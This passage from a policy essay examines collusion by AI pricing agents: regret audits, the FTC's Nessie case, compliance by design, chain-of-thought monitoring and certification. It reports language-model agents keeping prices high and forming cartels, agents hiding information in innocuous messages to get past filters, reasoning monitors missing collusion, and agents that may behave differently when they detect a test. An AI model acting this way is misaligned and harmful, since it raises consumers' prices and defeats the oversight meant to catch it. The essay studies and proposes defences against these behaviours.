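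Harrington's definition answers part of this objection. He would allow an agent to react to its rivals, as long as its price does not depend on their responding in a particular way. In the two-firm market, the best reply depends considerably on the rival's price, falling 11 cents when the rival cuts from $1.93 to $1.66, and Harrington would presumably allow it. So an auditor who knows costs and demand can get a figure from theory for a single round.

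For a real shop, the auditor must estimate both. An auditor who believes a unit costs $1.10, when it costs $1.00, will calculate the best reply to the rival's price cut as $1.60. An honest agent that charges $1.55 will then seem to have gone 5 cents too low, while the punishing agent in the table went only 8 cents too low. No such test can address Gal's longer-term worry about what happens to investment and entry when firms are not allowed to respond freely to one another.

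### What a ban might discourage

Harrington accepts that an overly broad prohibition would deprive society of some useful programs. Gal adds that firms may hesitate to invest in software that a regulator could later forbid. If the software is a neural network, it may be impossible to separate the prohibited strategy from the rest, and the firm would then lose the whole program. Harrington mainly replies that researchers know too little about algorithmic collusion to dismiss any approach, and that his simulations would show what society would lose under a given ban. This reply gives good reason to run the simulations but little reason to pass a ban before they are done.

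Gal would not regulate the code until economists have better models, with an exception for "facilitating practices". These are things a firm does that make coordination easier and bring no offsetting benefit, such as teaching an algorithm strategies for coordinating or giving it a price to converge on. The exception suits language models well because an investigator can find such a strategy in a prompt without running any tests. For example, a prompt might read "Hold at $1.93 while the competitor does, and answer any cut with a week at $1.47". But the exception would not catch P1, the prompt that led to the highest prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments, because it contained no such strategy or price.

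A firm could also adopt Harrington's distinction voluntarily, with an instruction such as "Take competitors' prices into account, but never set a price in order to change what a competitor will charge later." Unlike an order to earn as much as possible in each round, this permits introductory offers and saving stock for December. The firm could use the two histories to check whether the agent complies. But the instruction would not correct an agent that charges $2.00 only because it has never discovered that a lower price would earn it more.

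### Regulating speed and design instead

In *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, a note in the *NYU Law Review*, Chen (2026) argues that lawyers mistakenly imagine pricing algorithms as people who make offers and reach understandings, so they look for collusion and overlook other harms, including high prices that don't depend on threats. Chen would instead regulate structural traits: how firmly a firm is committed to a fixed program, what data the program uses, and who supplies it.

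Chen doubts that anyone knows how to impose a general duty not to collude on an algorithm. Compliance costs might also drive out all but a few large suppliers of pricing software, creating another concentrated market. Chen prefers narrow technical rules whose results outsiders can observe. One limits how often a firm may change its prices, as Austria and Australia have done for petrol. Another would have marketplaces give more prominence to sellers with a record of competitive prices, so that a price cut brings in more customers.

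Counting price changes is easier than judging best replies. But a daily limit would do little to weaken punishment, because high prices in the two-firm market can persist despite a lag of several weeks.

Chen's idea of commitment also fits older software better than language models. Firms seldom rewrite a conventional pricing program, so its rules stay fixed. An agent that keeps notes can change its approach within a week, and one with web access can find data that nobody planned to give it. But a general duty not to collude is easier to impose on a model that follows written instructions. Chen is sceptical of former European competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager's wish for algorithms to refuse offers of collusion. Claude Opus 5.5 did roughly that in the vending-machine games, but its predecessors formed cartels there, so a regulator could not assume that every model would refuse.

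### Amazon's Project Nessie

Harrington did not think Section 1 could support his prohibition, so he suggested Section 5 of the FTC Act, which requires no agreement. He recognised that the FTC might then have to weigh an algorithm's benefits against its harms, which would make the prohibition less absolute than he first proposed.

The FTC has since used Section 5 against a pricing algorithm, in its September 2023 suit against Amazon. It calls the algorithm, Project Nessie, a "secret algorithm" (quoted in PYMNTS). The FTC alleges that Nessie predicted on which products other online shops would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's prices for those products, and kept them up once the other shops had followed. The FTC estimates in its complaint that this earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. Amazon has said that it built Nessie to stop its price matching from pushing prices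 unsustainably low, and that it abandoned the project years ago. In its court papers, Amazon (2024) presents itself as a company that matches rivals' discounts.

The other shops may have only matched prices automatically. If so, Nessie could use their matching software to support a higher price without their knowledge. An auditor could look for this strategy with another pair of histories. In both, the agent has just raised its price from $1.47 to $1.93, but the rival follows in one and stays at $1.47 in the other. A program like the alleged Nessie would stay at $1.93 if the rival had followed and lower its price if it had not. An agent giving the best reply would also lower its price if the rival had stayed at $1.47, but it would undercut a rival that had followed, charging $1.66. Harrington's definition covers the alleged strategy almost word for word, since he says a non-collusive agent's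 price increase must not depend on rivals matching it.

Judge John Chun's 2024 ruling that the Nessie claim could proceed without an agreement only partly supports Harrington's choice of Section 5. The judge relied on an alleged anticompetitive purpose, and the FTC says Amazon created Nessie to find products on which rivals would follow its price increases. Harrington's booksellers had no such purpose, because they installed software to make money and did not know what strategy it would learn. A shop that rents a language model is probably in the same position.

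No court has yet decided whether Nessie was illegal. Fortune (2024) reported that Chun let the FTC's case go ahead but dismissed a few of the states' claims. In March 2025 he rejected New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's attempt to revive state-law claims over what Law360 calls the "price hike project". In April he held that the FTC could sue in federal court without also bringing an in-house case.

The trial has moved from October 2026 to March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*. Chun will hear it in Seattle without a jury. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that both sides answered each other's pretrial motions on November 25, with replies due on December 23. The motions may still narrow the claims, Rhodes adds. The arguments Rhodes describes are about a different part of the case, Amazon's pricing rules for outside sellers, which the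 FTC and the states blame for more than $11 billion a year in higher prices.

Even the March date is uncertain. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC disagree about keeping it, because a California judge has called the January start of a related state trial unrealistic. Tech Policy Press notes that Chun has also agreed to consider liability and remedies separately. If the FTC wins on Nessie, he will still have to decide what to order the company to do about its pricing algorithm, the problem Turner thought had no solution.

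## Auditing prices for regret

A court could order a seller to pass a numerical test and leave the choice of pricing algorithm to the seller. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes one such test. It would classify a firm's pricing as non-collusive if the firm's profit was close to the most it could have earned, given what its rivals actually charged. The shortfall in profit is called regret. An auditor can estimate it from the firm's records of prices and sales, without reading its code or messages.

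The reasoning is that a firm which keeps passing up a profitable price cut is either bad at pricing or counting on its rivals not to cut their prices either. The test doesn't distinguish between the two. Good pricing algorithms with low regret already exist, so Hartline and colleagues think the law could fairly require every firm that prices by algorithm to pass the test.

### Two kinds of regret

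Let $c$ be the firm's unit cost, $p^t$ its price in round $t$, and $x^t(p)$ the number of units it would have sold in that round at price $p$, with rivals' prices as they were. Its profit at price $p$ would have been $u^t(p)=(p-c)\,x^t(p)$. External regret compares the firm's actual profit over $T$ rounds with what the best single price would have earned:

$$R_{\text{ext}}=\max_{p}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u^t(p)-u^t(p^t)\right]$$

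Calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the firm used. A replacement rule $\sigma$ might turn every $1.93 into $1.66 and leave every $1.47 alone:

$$R_{\text{cal}}=\max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u^t(\sigma(p^t))-u^t(p^t)\right]$$

External regret and calibrated regret are equal for a firm that never changes its price. They differ when a firm uses information to set prices, as a hotel does when it charges more on weekdays because business travellers are in town. Hartline and colleagues give an example of a seller with a cost of 10 cents that can recognise customers with little to spend. It charges them 30 cents and everyone else 66 cents, the same as its rival. With their numbers, the seller earns an average of 17.8 cents per customer, and no single price would have earned more than 17.7, so it has no external regret. But it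 would have earned 19.1 if it had charged 60 cents whenever it charged 66. Only calibrated regret detects that the seller is declining to compete for the customers it can tell have money.

External regret can miss collusion even without such information. According to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), for any price above the competitive one, two firms facing logit demand can always charge at least that price while neither has external regret. The audit therefore uses calibrated regret, called "regret" from here on.

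### Regret in the two-firm market

When both firms hold a steady price, regret is easy to calculate from the demand formula.

| Both firms charge | Profit of each | Best price against that rival | Profit at that price | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.04 | 2.18 | $1.33 | 7.85 | 5.67 |
| $1.47 | 22.29 | $1.47 | 22.29 | 0 |
| $1.55 | 25.40 | $1.51 | 25.59 | 0.19 |
| $1.70 | 30.42 | $1.57 | 32.14 | 1.72 |
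| $1.93 | 33.75 | $1.66 | 41.17 | 7.42 |

An audit would flag both firms at the monopoly price and clear both at the competitive price. It would also flag the prices in the first row, where the GPT-5-mini agents ended up when told not to collude. This is useful to an owner whose agent has taken that instruction too far. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), which compares language-model sellers with conventional learning algorithms, also counts bidding at cost as a failure.

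It would be odd, though, for a competition authority to punish a shop for charging too little. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) accept that sellers who optimise badly will fail the audit, but argue that a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use an algorithm that does so. A simpler fix would be to count only the profit a firm gave up by not charging less.

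That one-sided test would still rule out high prices if both firms passed it with no regret. If the highest price either firm ever charges is above $1.47, then whenever a firm charges it, its rival is charging the same or less, and the firm would have earned more at some lower price. That firm therefore has regret, so both firms can have no regret only if the highest price is no more than $1.47. The full test has the same effect. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) traces the underlying theorem about swap regret to 2000.

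A real audit has to tolerate some regret, so it can miss some high prices. In the table, when both firms charge $1.70, each keeps most of the extra profit from monopoly pricing, but its regret is less than a quarter of what it would be at the monopoly price. An auditor who tolerates a regret of 2 per round would clear both firms.

### The records an auditor needs

Outside a simulation, nobody knows what a firm would have sold at a price it didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues solve this by having the firm choose its prices partly at random. For each round, the firm must record the price charged, the units sold, and the probability of each price.

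Suppose an agent facing a rival at $1.93 charges $1.93 with probability 0.9 and $1.66 with probability 0.1. In each round when it charges $1.66, it sells 62.2 units. The auditor divides 62.2 by 0.1 and enters 622 for that round, then enters zero for $1.66 in every other round. Over many rounds the entries average 62.2, which is what the agent would have sold per round by always charging $1.66. The auditor can then calculate the gain from replacing each price with each other price, pick the best replacement for each, and add up those gains.

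The 2024 version required a firm to use every possible price with some probability. The 2025 refinement drops this requirement but assumes the worst about any price the firm never tries. If an agent charges $1.47 in every round, the auditor must allow that all 47.1 of its customers might have paid $1.93. The agent would fail despite having no actual regret, because the auditor cannot confirm this from its record.

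Most language-model pricing agents write a single price, so they would have this problem. A firm could fix it without changing the model by adding a small program that occasionally replaces the agent's price with a random one. Alternatively, the model could write a probability for each allowed price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents that did this every 25 rounds, after receiving a summary of past results. When two such agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level. Agents that saw the raw price history and wrote one price per round kept prices high.

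### Unknown costs

The auditor usually knows only a range for the firm's unit cost, so the audit uses whichever cost in the range makes the firm's regret smallest. This can greatly understate the regret. Two firms that charge $1.93 have a regret of 7.42 at their true cost of $1.00, but only about 3.05 if the auditor thinks the cost could be $1.20. If the auditor cannot rule out a cost of $1.53, the monopoly price looks fully competitive.

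A firm can benefit from an auditor's uncertainty about its costs without lying about them. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning programs that used their true costs, 0.10 and 0.20. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first program's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. An auditor who allowed regret of up to 0.006 and considered a cost of 0.30 plausible would have cleared it.

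They suggest that the regulator investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and that suppliers of pricing software log the costs their customers enter. This brings back part of the work that Turner and Posner wanted to keep away from judges. That work is still easier than setting a price, because the auditor needs only a reasonable upper limit on cost.

### How many rounds, and what a pass guarantees

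Because the estimates are noisy, the auditor adds a margin of error that shrinks as the records accumulate. A sufficient number of rounds is

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^{2}$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest of them, $\underline{\pi}$ the smallest probability the firm gives to any price it uses, and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of error. The regret target $r$ is measured per potential customer. After that many rounds, a firm whose records limit its regret to $r$ or less will pass with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A firm with regret of $2r$ or more, even at the most favourable plausible cost, will fail with the same probability. In between, either result is possible.

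The monopoly price produces regret of 0.074 per potential customer, so an audit that reliably catches it needs $r$ to be about 0.037. With five possible prices up to $2, each used at least 2 per cent of the time, and a 5 per cent chance of error, the formula gives 2.6 billion rounds. A shop that changes its price every hour would need about 300,000 years to complete them. A marketplace that has a million customers a day and draws a new price for each one would need about seven years.

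The formula is very cautious because it allows demand to change in any way from round to round, and a practical audit could probably work with much less data. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the audit for online markets with frequent sales. They also describe a related test by Chassang and colleagues for procurement auctions. That test avoids some of the difficulty because the auction's rules determine who would have won at a different bid.

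A pass means the firm's prices were close to its best replies for at least one plausible cost. It doesn't guarantee that those prices were low, because the best reply to a rival's high price is also high. For example, an agent that charges $1.66 against a rival at $1.93 has no regret.

### High prices without threats

The main objection is based on this gap. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a firm with a low-regret algorithm can end up charging high prices because its rival has committed to a fixed pricing policy.

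For a mild example, suppose the rival in the two-firm market charges $1.64 in every round, whatever happens. An agent that minimises its regret will learn to charge about $1.55, its most profitable price against that rival. It then earns 29.5 a round and the rival earns 23.7, so both do better than the 22.3 each would earn by competing. The rival cannot be threatening anyone, because its price never responds to anything.

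Arunachaleswaran and colleagues mainly study a market where the effect is much stronger. The two products are identical, cost nothing to supply, and are worth $1 to every customer, who buys from the cheaper seller. Suppose the rival picks a price at random between zero and $1 in each round, with every price equally likely. An agent charging $p$ makes the sale with probability $1-p$, so it earns $p(1-p)$ on average. Its best price is 50 cents, which earns it 25 cents per customer. The rival makes the sale whenever its price is below 50 cents, so it earns 12.5 cents per customer on average. Customers pay an average of 37.5 cents, whereas competition would push the price almost to zero.

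A better-chosen random policy nearly doubles that. When Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the rival's best policy numerically, the average price came to about $2/e$, or 74 per cent of the monopoly price. A simplified version with continuous prices shows why. The rival randomizes its price so that it charges more than $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$, for any $p$ between 37 cents and just under $1. Whatever price the agent charges in that range, it earns $p\times 1/(ep)=1/e$, or 37 cents, on average. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer a low price, and a tiny adjustment to the rival's policy makes the highest price slightly better. Once the agent charges almost $1, the rival makes the sale whenever it charges less, and the rival also earns 37 cents on average.

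The rival doesn't need to find this exact policy. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, and both firms share in the profit. The fraction they can prove is small. They also show that a calibrated low-regret algorithm and the rival's best fixed policy form an approximate equilibrium, so neither firm could gain much by switching to another program.

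Harrington and Calvano would not call this collusion, because neither firm makes threats. It isn't a failure to optimise either, since neither firm could do appreciably better. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues attribute the high prices to commitment, because a firm that deploys an algorithm is bound by it for a while. They suggest the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to cover strategies without explicit threats, but they don't propose a new definition.

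Hartline and colleagues reply that the rival would fail the audit. When the rival charges $1.64 and the agent charges $1.55, the rival could have earned 25.4 by charging $1.50 instead, which gives it a regret of about 1.7. Its regret is far larger in the market with identical products, where it could have undercut the agent by a cent in every round and earned nearly $1 per customer. The reply is correct if the law requires every seller to pass and the tolerance is small. But the rival was right not to cut its price, because the agent would soon have followed any lasting cut. The rival profits by influencing other firms' prices, which the regret calculation holds fixed.

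If an audit covers only one firm, that firm can pass even when prices are high, and it has no financial reason to object to them. Language models can produce a similar pattern. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full price history with one that could not see its rival's prices, the first held a high price and the second learned to charge less. Occasionally, the first agent cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Such patterns could keep both firms' prices above cost.

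### An outcome definition for a single firm

Low regret is defined by outcomes, because the auditor looks at the profit that a firm's prices earned, not at how the firm chose them. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the coin picks the competitive algorithm, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin.

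The definition avoids one drawback of a price limit, which a firm may break by responding sensibly to its rivals. A price of $1.66 passes against a rival at $1.93 but has a regret of about 2.7 against a rival at $1.47. A firm can always comply by its own efforts, even though it cannot control the market price.

Auditing for regret also catches agents that a ban on punishment would miss. Tran and Yu's agents that charged $2.00 without ever punishing a price cut had a regret of about 10.4. An auditor could not distinguish them from a working cartel, which matters if the penalty depends on blame but not if the aim is to lower prices. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) instead tests whether agents' bids still move together after allowing for the features of each order.

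Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) have since argued, in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, that rules about information cannot replace a test like this. They prove that in some games a learner with no calibrated regret must do better than any fixed action would have done. In the simplest case, the best action changes halfway through. A good learner has to change with it, so its choices reveal valuable information about what the other side is doing. A law against all implicit exchange of information would therefore forbid some competitive learning. They recommend statistical tests, a legal safe harbour for algorithms that pass, and closer scrutiny of shared suppliers. They are less convincing when they present California's and New York's new laws as bans on algorithms, since California's main prohibition still requires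 a conspiracy.

No American court could impose the audit under Section 1 of the Sherman Act as it stands. Four phone carriers that lawfully followed each other's price increases might well have failed it.

### Regret as a training target

A developer could train an agent to have low regret instead of high long-run profit. The most a firm could have earned in a round doesn't depend on the price it charged, so rewarding low regret in each round is the same as rewarding that round's profit and ignoring later rounds.

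Tran and Yu tried this with their small Qwen model, though not to reduce regret. When they rewarded only current profit, the agent's price was close to the competitive level, with a collusion index of 0.00 after training against a copy of itself and 0.05 after training against the persistent undercutter. When later profits counted too, the index after training against the undercutter was 1.16. But the agents trained on current profit also learned only a fixed markup, so they would fail a two-sided audit in a market with much higher costs and prices. Training therefore needs to include markets with different costs and demand.

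A prompt is a weaker tool. Bichler and colleagues point out that a language model may pass up a profitable price cut, and so incur regret, because it expects the cut to lower its rival's future prices. A conventional low-regret algorithm is an alternative, but it can be slow. In their simulations, pairs of algorithms that used the rival's price settled near the competitive price within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own results typically took about 600,000. One standard algorithm, which favours prices it has tried less often, stayed near the highest allowed price when it played against a copy of itself.

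This training target would discourage introductory offers and saving stock for December, as would an order to earn as much as possible in each round. An audit that counted only the gains the agent could have made by charging less would still flag saving stock, but not introductory offers.

### Who could demand the records

A regulator would need new legislation to make firms randomise their prices and record the probability of each price. Plaintiffs can already obtain a firm's prices and sales in discovery, but they can seldom get the probabilities, which most firms have no reason to record. A court-appointed monitor like RealPage's could collect them if the settlement required it. An advantage of the audit over other data requests is that it needs only one firm's records, so nobody has to pool competitors' figures.

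Hartline and colleagues say the test could also be used on platforms such as Airbnb and eBay, which recommend prices or pricing software to their sellers and could face liability if the software raises prices. An online marketplace already has its sellers' prices and sales, and enough customers to make the statistics feasible. It would still need the sellers' costs, which they may hesitate to disclose to a company like Amazon that also competes with them.

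## Compliance by design inside the firm

Unlike an outside auditor, a firm knows its own costs, can read every prompt, and can test its agent before the agent sets a price for a real customer. Since 2017 competition officials have urged firms to use these advantages to build pricing systems that cannot, or are unlikely to, break competition law. This is usually called compliance by design.

### From Vestager's speech to Deng and Lim

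Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called for "antitrust compliance by design" at a conference in Berlin in March 2017. According to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, she took the idea from EU data-protection law, which requires companies to build privacy into a service from the start. She wanted firms to build pricing algorithms that cannot collude. Whether firms can do this depends on what counts as colluding. A firm can do much to prevent its agent from making an agreement by giving it no way to contact anyone, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent won't keep prices high by some other route.

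In *Algorithmic Antitrust Compliance*, the economist Ai Deng (2019) asked whether algorithms that might collude on their own could also be made to comply automatically, and looked to AI research for technical frameworks. With this approach, the firm builds the restraint into the algorithm. The experiments with Q-learning programs suggest that this can work, since changing how the programs explored brought their prices down almost to cost. But a firm that rents a language model cannot change how the model learned. It controls only the prompt, the data, the tools the agent can use, and the checks around them.

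The law professor Daryl Lim doubts that the evidence yet justifies heavier regulation, but suggests that the law could require firms to declare their pricing algorithms, much as they already notify the government of large mergers. It could also require a firm's lawyers to make sure someone reviews how the firm exchanges information. Courts could treat algorithmic pricing as a plus factor, but only if rivals used similar algorithms when better ones were available, or made their algorithms or data easier for each other to observe. That limit would exempt most shops that rent the same leading language model, because they can say they chose it because it was the best.

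### What the authorities ask for now

American prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it and what sentence to recommend. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs in Criminal Antitrust Investigations* (2024) lists the questions they should ask. Several are about AI, including whether compliance staff understand the tool and helped to deploy it, whether the company monitors the tool's decisions for antitrust violations, and how quickly it can detect and correct a bad decision. Prosecutors may also ask whether the company tracks its contacts with competitors and uses statistical tests to look for violations.

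The guidance isn't binding, and it deals mainly with crimes, which in pricing means agreements. A firm could answer all of the guidance's questions well while its agent kept charging the monopoly price without contacting anyone.

Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that "The model did it" is not compliance but "the beginning of the next question". A manager can't rely on a lawyer's approval either, because the government has to prove only that the conduct was intentional, not that the manager knew it was a crime. In his view, "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". That covers a manager who knowingly uses an agent to run a cartel. It is less clear how this view applies to a manager whose agent joins one without the manager's knowledge, and Glad said he was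 not announcing a theory for charging such cases.

The European Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines, which cover cooperation between competitors, compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction or control. A firm is therefore liable for illegal pricing even if an algorithm chose the prices. The Commission has also begun a broad review of pricing algorithms, and its acting competition chief said in March 2026 that staff had already found "red flags" (Crofts, 2026, *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*).

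Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives the most specific advice about language models. Its *AI and collusion* (2026) suggests that firms stress-test the wording of their prompts and consider adding explicit anti-collusion constraints. A firm needs to do both, because in experiments much the same constraint lowered prices with GPT-5.4 and raised them with a small DeepSeek model. The CMA also points out that it can investigate a whole market and remedy coordination there without deciding whether it was tacit or explicit. So a British firm whose agent lawfully keeps prices high may still be ordered to make changes.

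### One firm with one agent

Suppose a firm in the two-firm market wants to hand its pricing to a language-model agent.

The firm should start by removing any warning against undermining profitability from the agent's objective, since prompt P1 included one and produced high prices without mentioning collusion. It could use the instruction based on Harrington's distinction, which lets an agent react to competitors' prices but not try to influence them. It should then test ten different wordings of that instruction. If the average price varies by only a few cents, the agent is probably following the instruction's meaning. A larger gap, such as $1.50 with one version and $1.80 with another, means the wording is affecting prices in a way nobody intended. The firm should also run the prompt without the anti-collusion sentence to find out whether the sentence helps.

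Next, the firm would separate its data. It would list every source the agent can read, with its owner and date, and block any that contain a competitor's confidential figures. Donoho also warns against training a tool on prices that were themselves fixed. Similarly, an agent that reads a price history can take a former cartel's prices as normal. The firm would also need to protect its own data, because most AI providers train their models on what users type unless told otherwise, as Glad notes, and competitors who knew that could use a shared model to pass information to each other. Good evidence of separation would include the provider's written commitment not to train on the firm's data. It would also include a test in which the firm puts an invented price for a competitor in a file the agent should not be able to open, changes it several times, and checks that the agent's prices don't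 respond.

The simplest way to limit the agent's contacts is to give it no email account. If it must write to suppliers, every message should pass through a separate program that blocks known competitors, sends the standard refusal when one proposes a deal, and forwards the proposal to a lawyer. Donoho also advises against letting a pricing tool negotiate anything that looks like a contract. A filter that searches for suspicious words is weaker protection. The CMA cites research by Motwani and colleagues in which agents learned to hide sensitive information in a message about the weather when told not to share it directly.

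The firm can test the limits on its agent's contacts by sending it fake invitations to collude from a competitor, a wholesaler that also runs a shop, and a software supplier claiming to pass on what others plan to charge. If the agent handles all 60 such messages correctly, the firm can be about 95 per cent confident that it mishandles fewer than one in 20 messages of that kind. This confidence doesn't extend to kinds of message the firm didn't test.

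The pre-launch test needs several different rivals, because an agent may compete with a copy of itself and still follow another seller's price up.

| Rival in the test | What an agent that competes should charge | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent, both starting at $1.93 | Falls to about $1.47 | Stays near $1.93 |
| A program that always charges $1.93 | About $1.66 | Matches $1.93 |
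| A program that always charges $1.47 | About $1.47 | Keeps trying higher prices |
| A program at $1.93 that cuts to $1.66 | About $1.55 after the cut | Holds $1.93 before the cut, then drops to $1.47 |
| An agent running another developer's model | Close to the best reply each round | Both prices drift upward |

A handful of runs is too few to settle any of this. When Riemer and colleagues ran the small DeepSeek model 20 times with a plain profit prompt, they could estimate its average price to within 7 cents. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to 5 cents would take about 40 runs. With the instruction to avoid collusion, the margin was 18 cents, and reducing it to 5 would take about 270 runs. The firm must also guess the demand formula, so it should repeat the tests with several guesses.

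After launch, the firm needs a log of every price, with the model version, prompt, notes and data behind it. Without the log, the firm cannot show that its agent acted independently, though some managers may prefer not to keep one because, as Glad says, prosecutors expect to use such records. The log is good enough if someone outside the pricing team can pick a day at random, give the same model the same inputs, and get similar prices. The firm can also use the log to check whether the link between its prices and its unsold stock has weakened, since a seller that competes will usually cut its price when stock builds up. In the tenants' case against RealPage, as Donoho recounts, the judge found it persuasive that the link between rents and unlet apartments had weakened after the alleged conspiracy began.

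Finally, some decisions should go to a person who has the power to switch the agent off. The triggers might be any message from a competitor, a price well above the range seen in testing, or a price rise that costs and stock don't explain. The Justice Department asks how quickly a firm corrects faults, and the firm can measure this by planting faults in a copy of the system and timing the response. If an agent sets 5,000 prices a day, a fault that takes two days to correct affects 10,000 prices, while one corrected within an hour affects about 200.

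An alert also tells the firm about possible collusion. Glad says intent depends on "what you knew and what you did with what you knew", so a manager who ignores a warning about a proposed cartel may be worse off than one who never received it. The engineer who wrote the alert may also notice that it was ignored, and could be rewarded for reporting it. The Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, of $1 million, in January 2026, and the CMA offers up to £250,000.

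### Reading the agent's reasoning

Reading the agent's chain of thought, the text it writes before setting each price, would be much cheaper. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether this could replace a check on prices. They ran nine models against copies of themselves in the two-firm market, and eight of the nine in a three-firm market.

For the two-firm runs, another language model listed every cause and effect that an agent mentioned, such as "my competitor's price affects my sales". Lee and Park then used statistical tests to find which factors predicted which others in the market's records. They scored the overlap between the agent's list and the test results from 0 to 1, so an agent scores high if it names the influences that the tests found.

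| Model | Collusion index from profit, as reported | Recalculated | Accuracy of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.90 | 0.67 |

The recalculated column corrects what appears to be an error. An index based on the firms' average profit cannot exceed 1, because no pair of prices yields a higher average profit than the monopoly price. Yet Lee and Park report 1.04 for Sonnet 4.5 under one prompt. Their appendix lists profits per 100 customers of 18.3 at the competitive price and 31.6 at the monopoly price, but the demand formula gives 22.3 and 33.7. With the higher figures, Haiku 4.5 looks almost competitive. GPT-5 still earned more than the competitive profit, and its index of 0.27 with three firms needs little correction.

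Of the nine models, GPT-5 had the most accurate reasoning, but its prices were still too high. A compliance officer who checked only whether the agent had described its decisions honestly would have approved it. Across the models, the accuracy of the reasoning had no clear relationship to collusion.

The experiment doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's subtitle, that monitoring the chain of thought "cannot detect collusion". Lee and Park never had a reviewer read the reasoning and guess which agents were colluding. They compared the tone of the reasoning with the agent's pricing, and found the closest match in the two Claude models. But they classed a price as cooperative only if it was higher than the rival's last price. Two agents that both held their price at $1.92 would be classed as neutral, so bland reasoning from them would count as an accurate description of their pricing.

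Riemer and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*. They altered a model's internal activity, which raised its profits from the competitive level most of the way to the monopoly level. Seven language models read the reasoning, and none could reliably tell the difference. Few firms would alter a model this way, but the result shows that a model's prices can change while its written reasoning stays much the same.

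Searching an agent's reasoning for plans to email a rival about a price floor is still worthwhile. Such a plan is a good reason to stop the agent, but finding none is weak evidence that its prices are competitive.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

A firm that designs its own tests can make them easy to pass. Riemer and colleagues therefore want the law to require independent certification before a reasoning agent may make market decisions, and to presume that a firm using an uncertified agent intends to collude. They argue that the law lets people follow each other's prices only because tacit collusion is hard for people to sustain, and that this justification disappears if agents can sustain it easily.

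Riemer and colleagues leave the full test for others to design but set out what it must include. The examiner would keep the test markets off the public internet and change them often, so developers could not train models to pass. The agent would face copies of itself, sellers known to collude and sellers known to compete. The examiner would judge prices and profits and ignore what the agent wrote. An agent that priced irrationally low would also fail. Any change to the prompt or the model would void the certificate.

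The proposed collusion index is based on profit, so an agent could fail the test by competing with one of the proposed rivals, a seller whose price is fixed at $1.93. The agent should undercut that seller by charging $1.66. It would then earn 41.2 a round, which is more than the monopoly profit and gives an index of about 1.65. Averaged over both firms, the index would still be 0.73. Measuring regret instead, as Hartline and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

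Running the tests once need not be expensive, though cost is a common objection. Testing against five kinds of rival, with 40 runs for each and 300 rounds per run, takes 60,000 prices, or $600 at an assumed cent per price. Repeating the tests after each change to the prompt or model costs more. Suppose a shop needs separate certificates for 20 kinds of product, rewrites its prompt every month, and uses a model that the developer updates six times a year. It would need 360 certificates a year, at $216,000 for the model fees alone, which a large marketplace could afford but a small shop could not. A certificate that covered a model across many uses would be cheaper, but it would guarantee less because prompts affect prices so much.

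Voluntary certification would not solve the problem, because the firms that most need it have little reason to seek it. In the two-firm market, moving from the monopoly price to the competitive price costs each firm about a third of its profit. A firm whose rivals already compete gives up nothing by using a certified agent, so the volunteers would mostly come from markets where prices were already low.

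Agents may also recognise when they are being tested. Riemer and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory. They suggest looking for signs of this recognition in the model's internal activity, since its written reasoning may not reveal it. An examiner could also compare an agent's test prices with its live market prices, although someone would then have to estimate the competitive price in the live market.

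Certification would in effect forbid some pricing that the Sherman Act allows, so it would need new legislation. Riemer and colleagues accept that many legislatures might refuse, but see laws such as California's AB 325 as a first step.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

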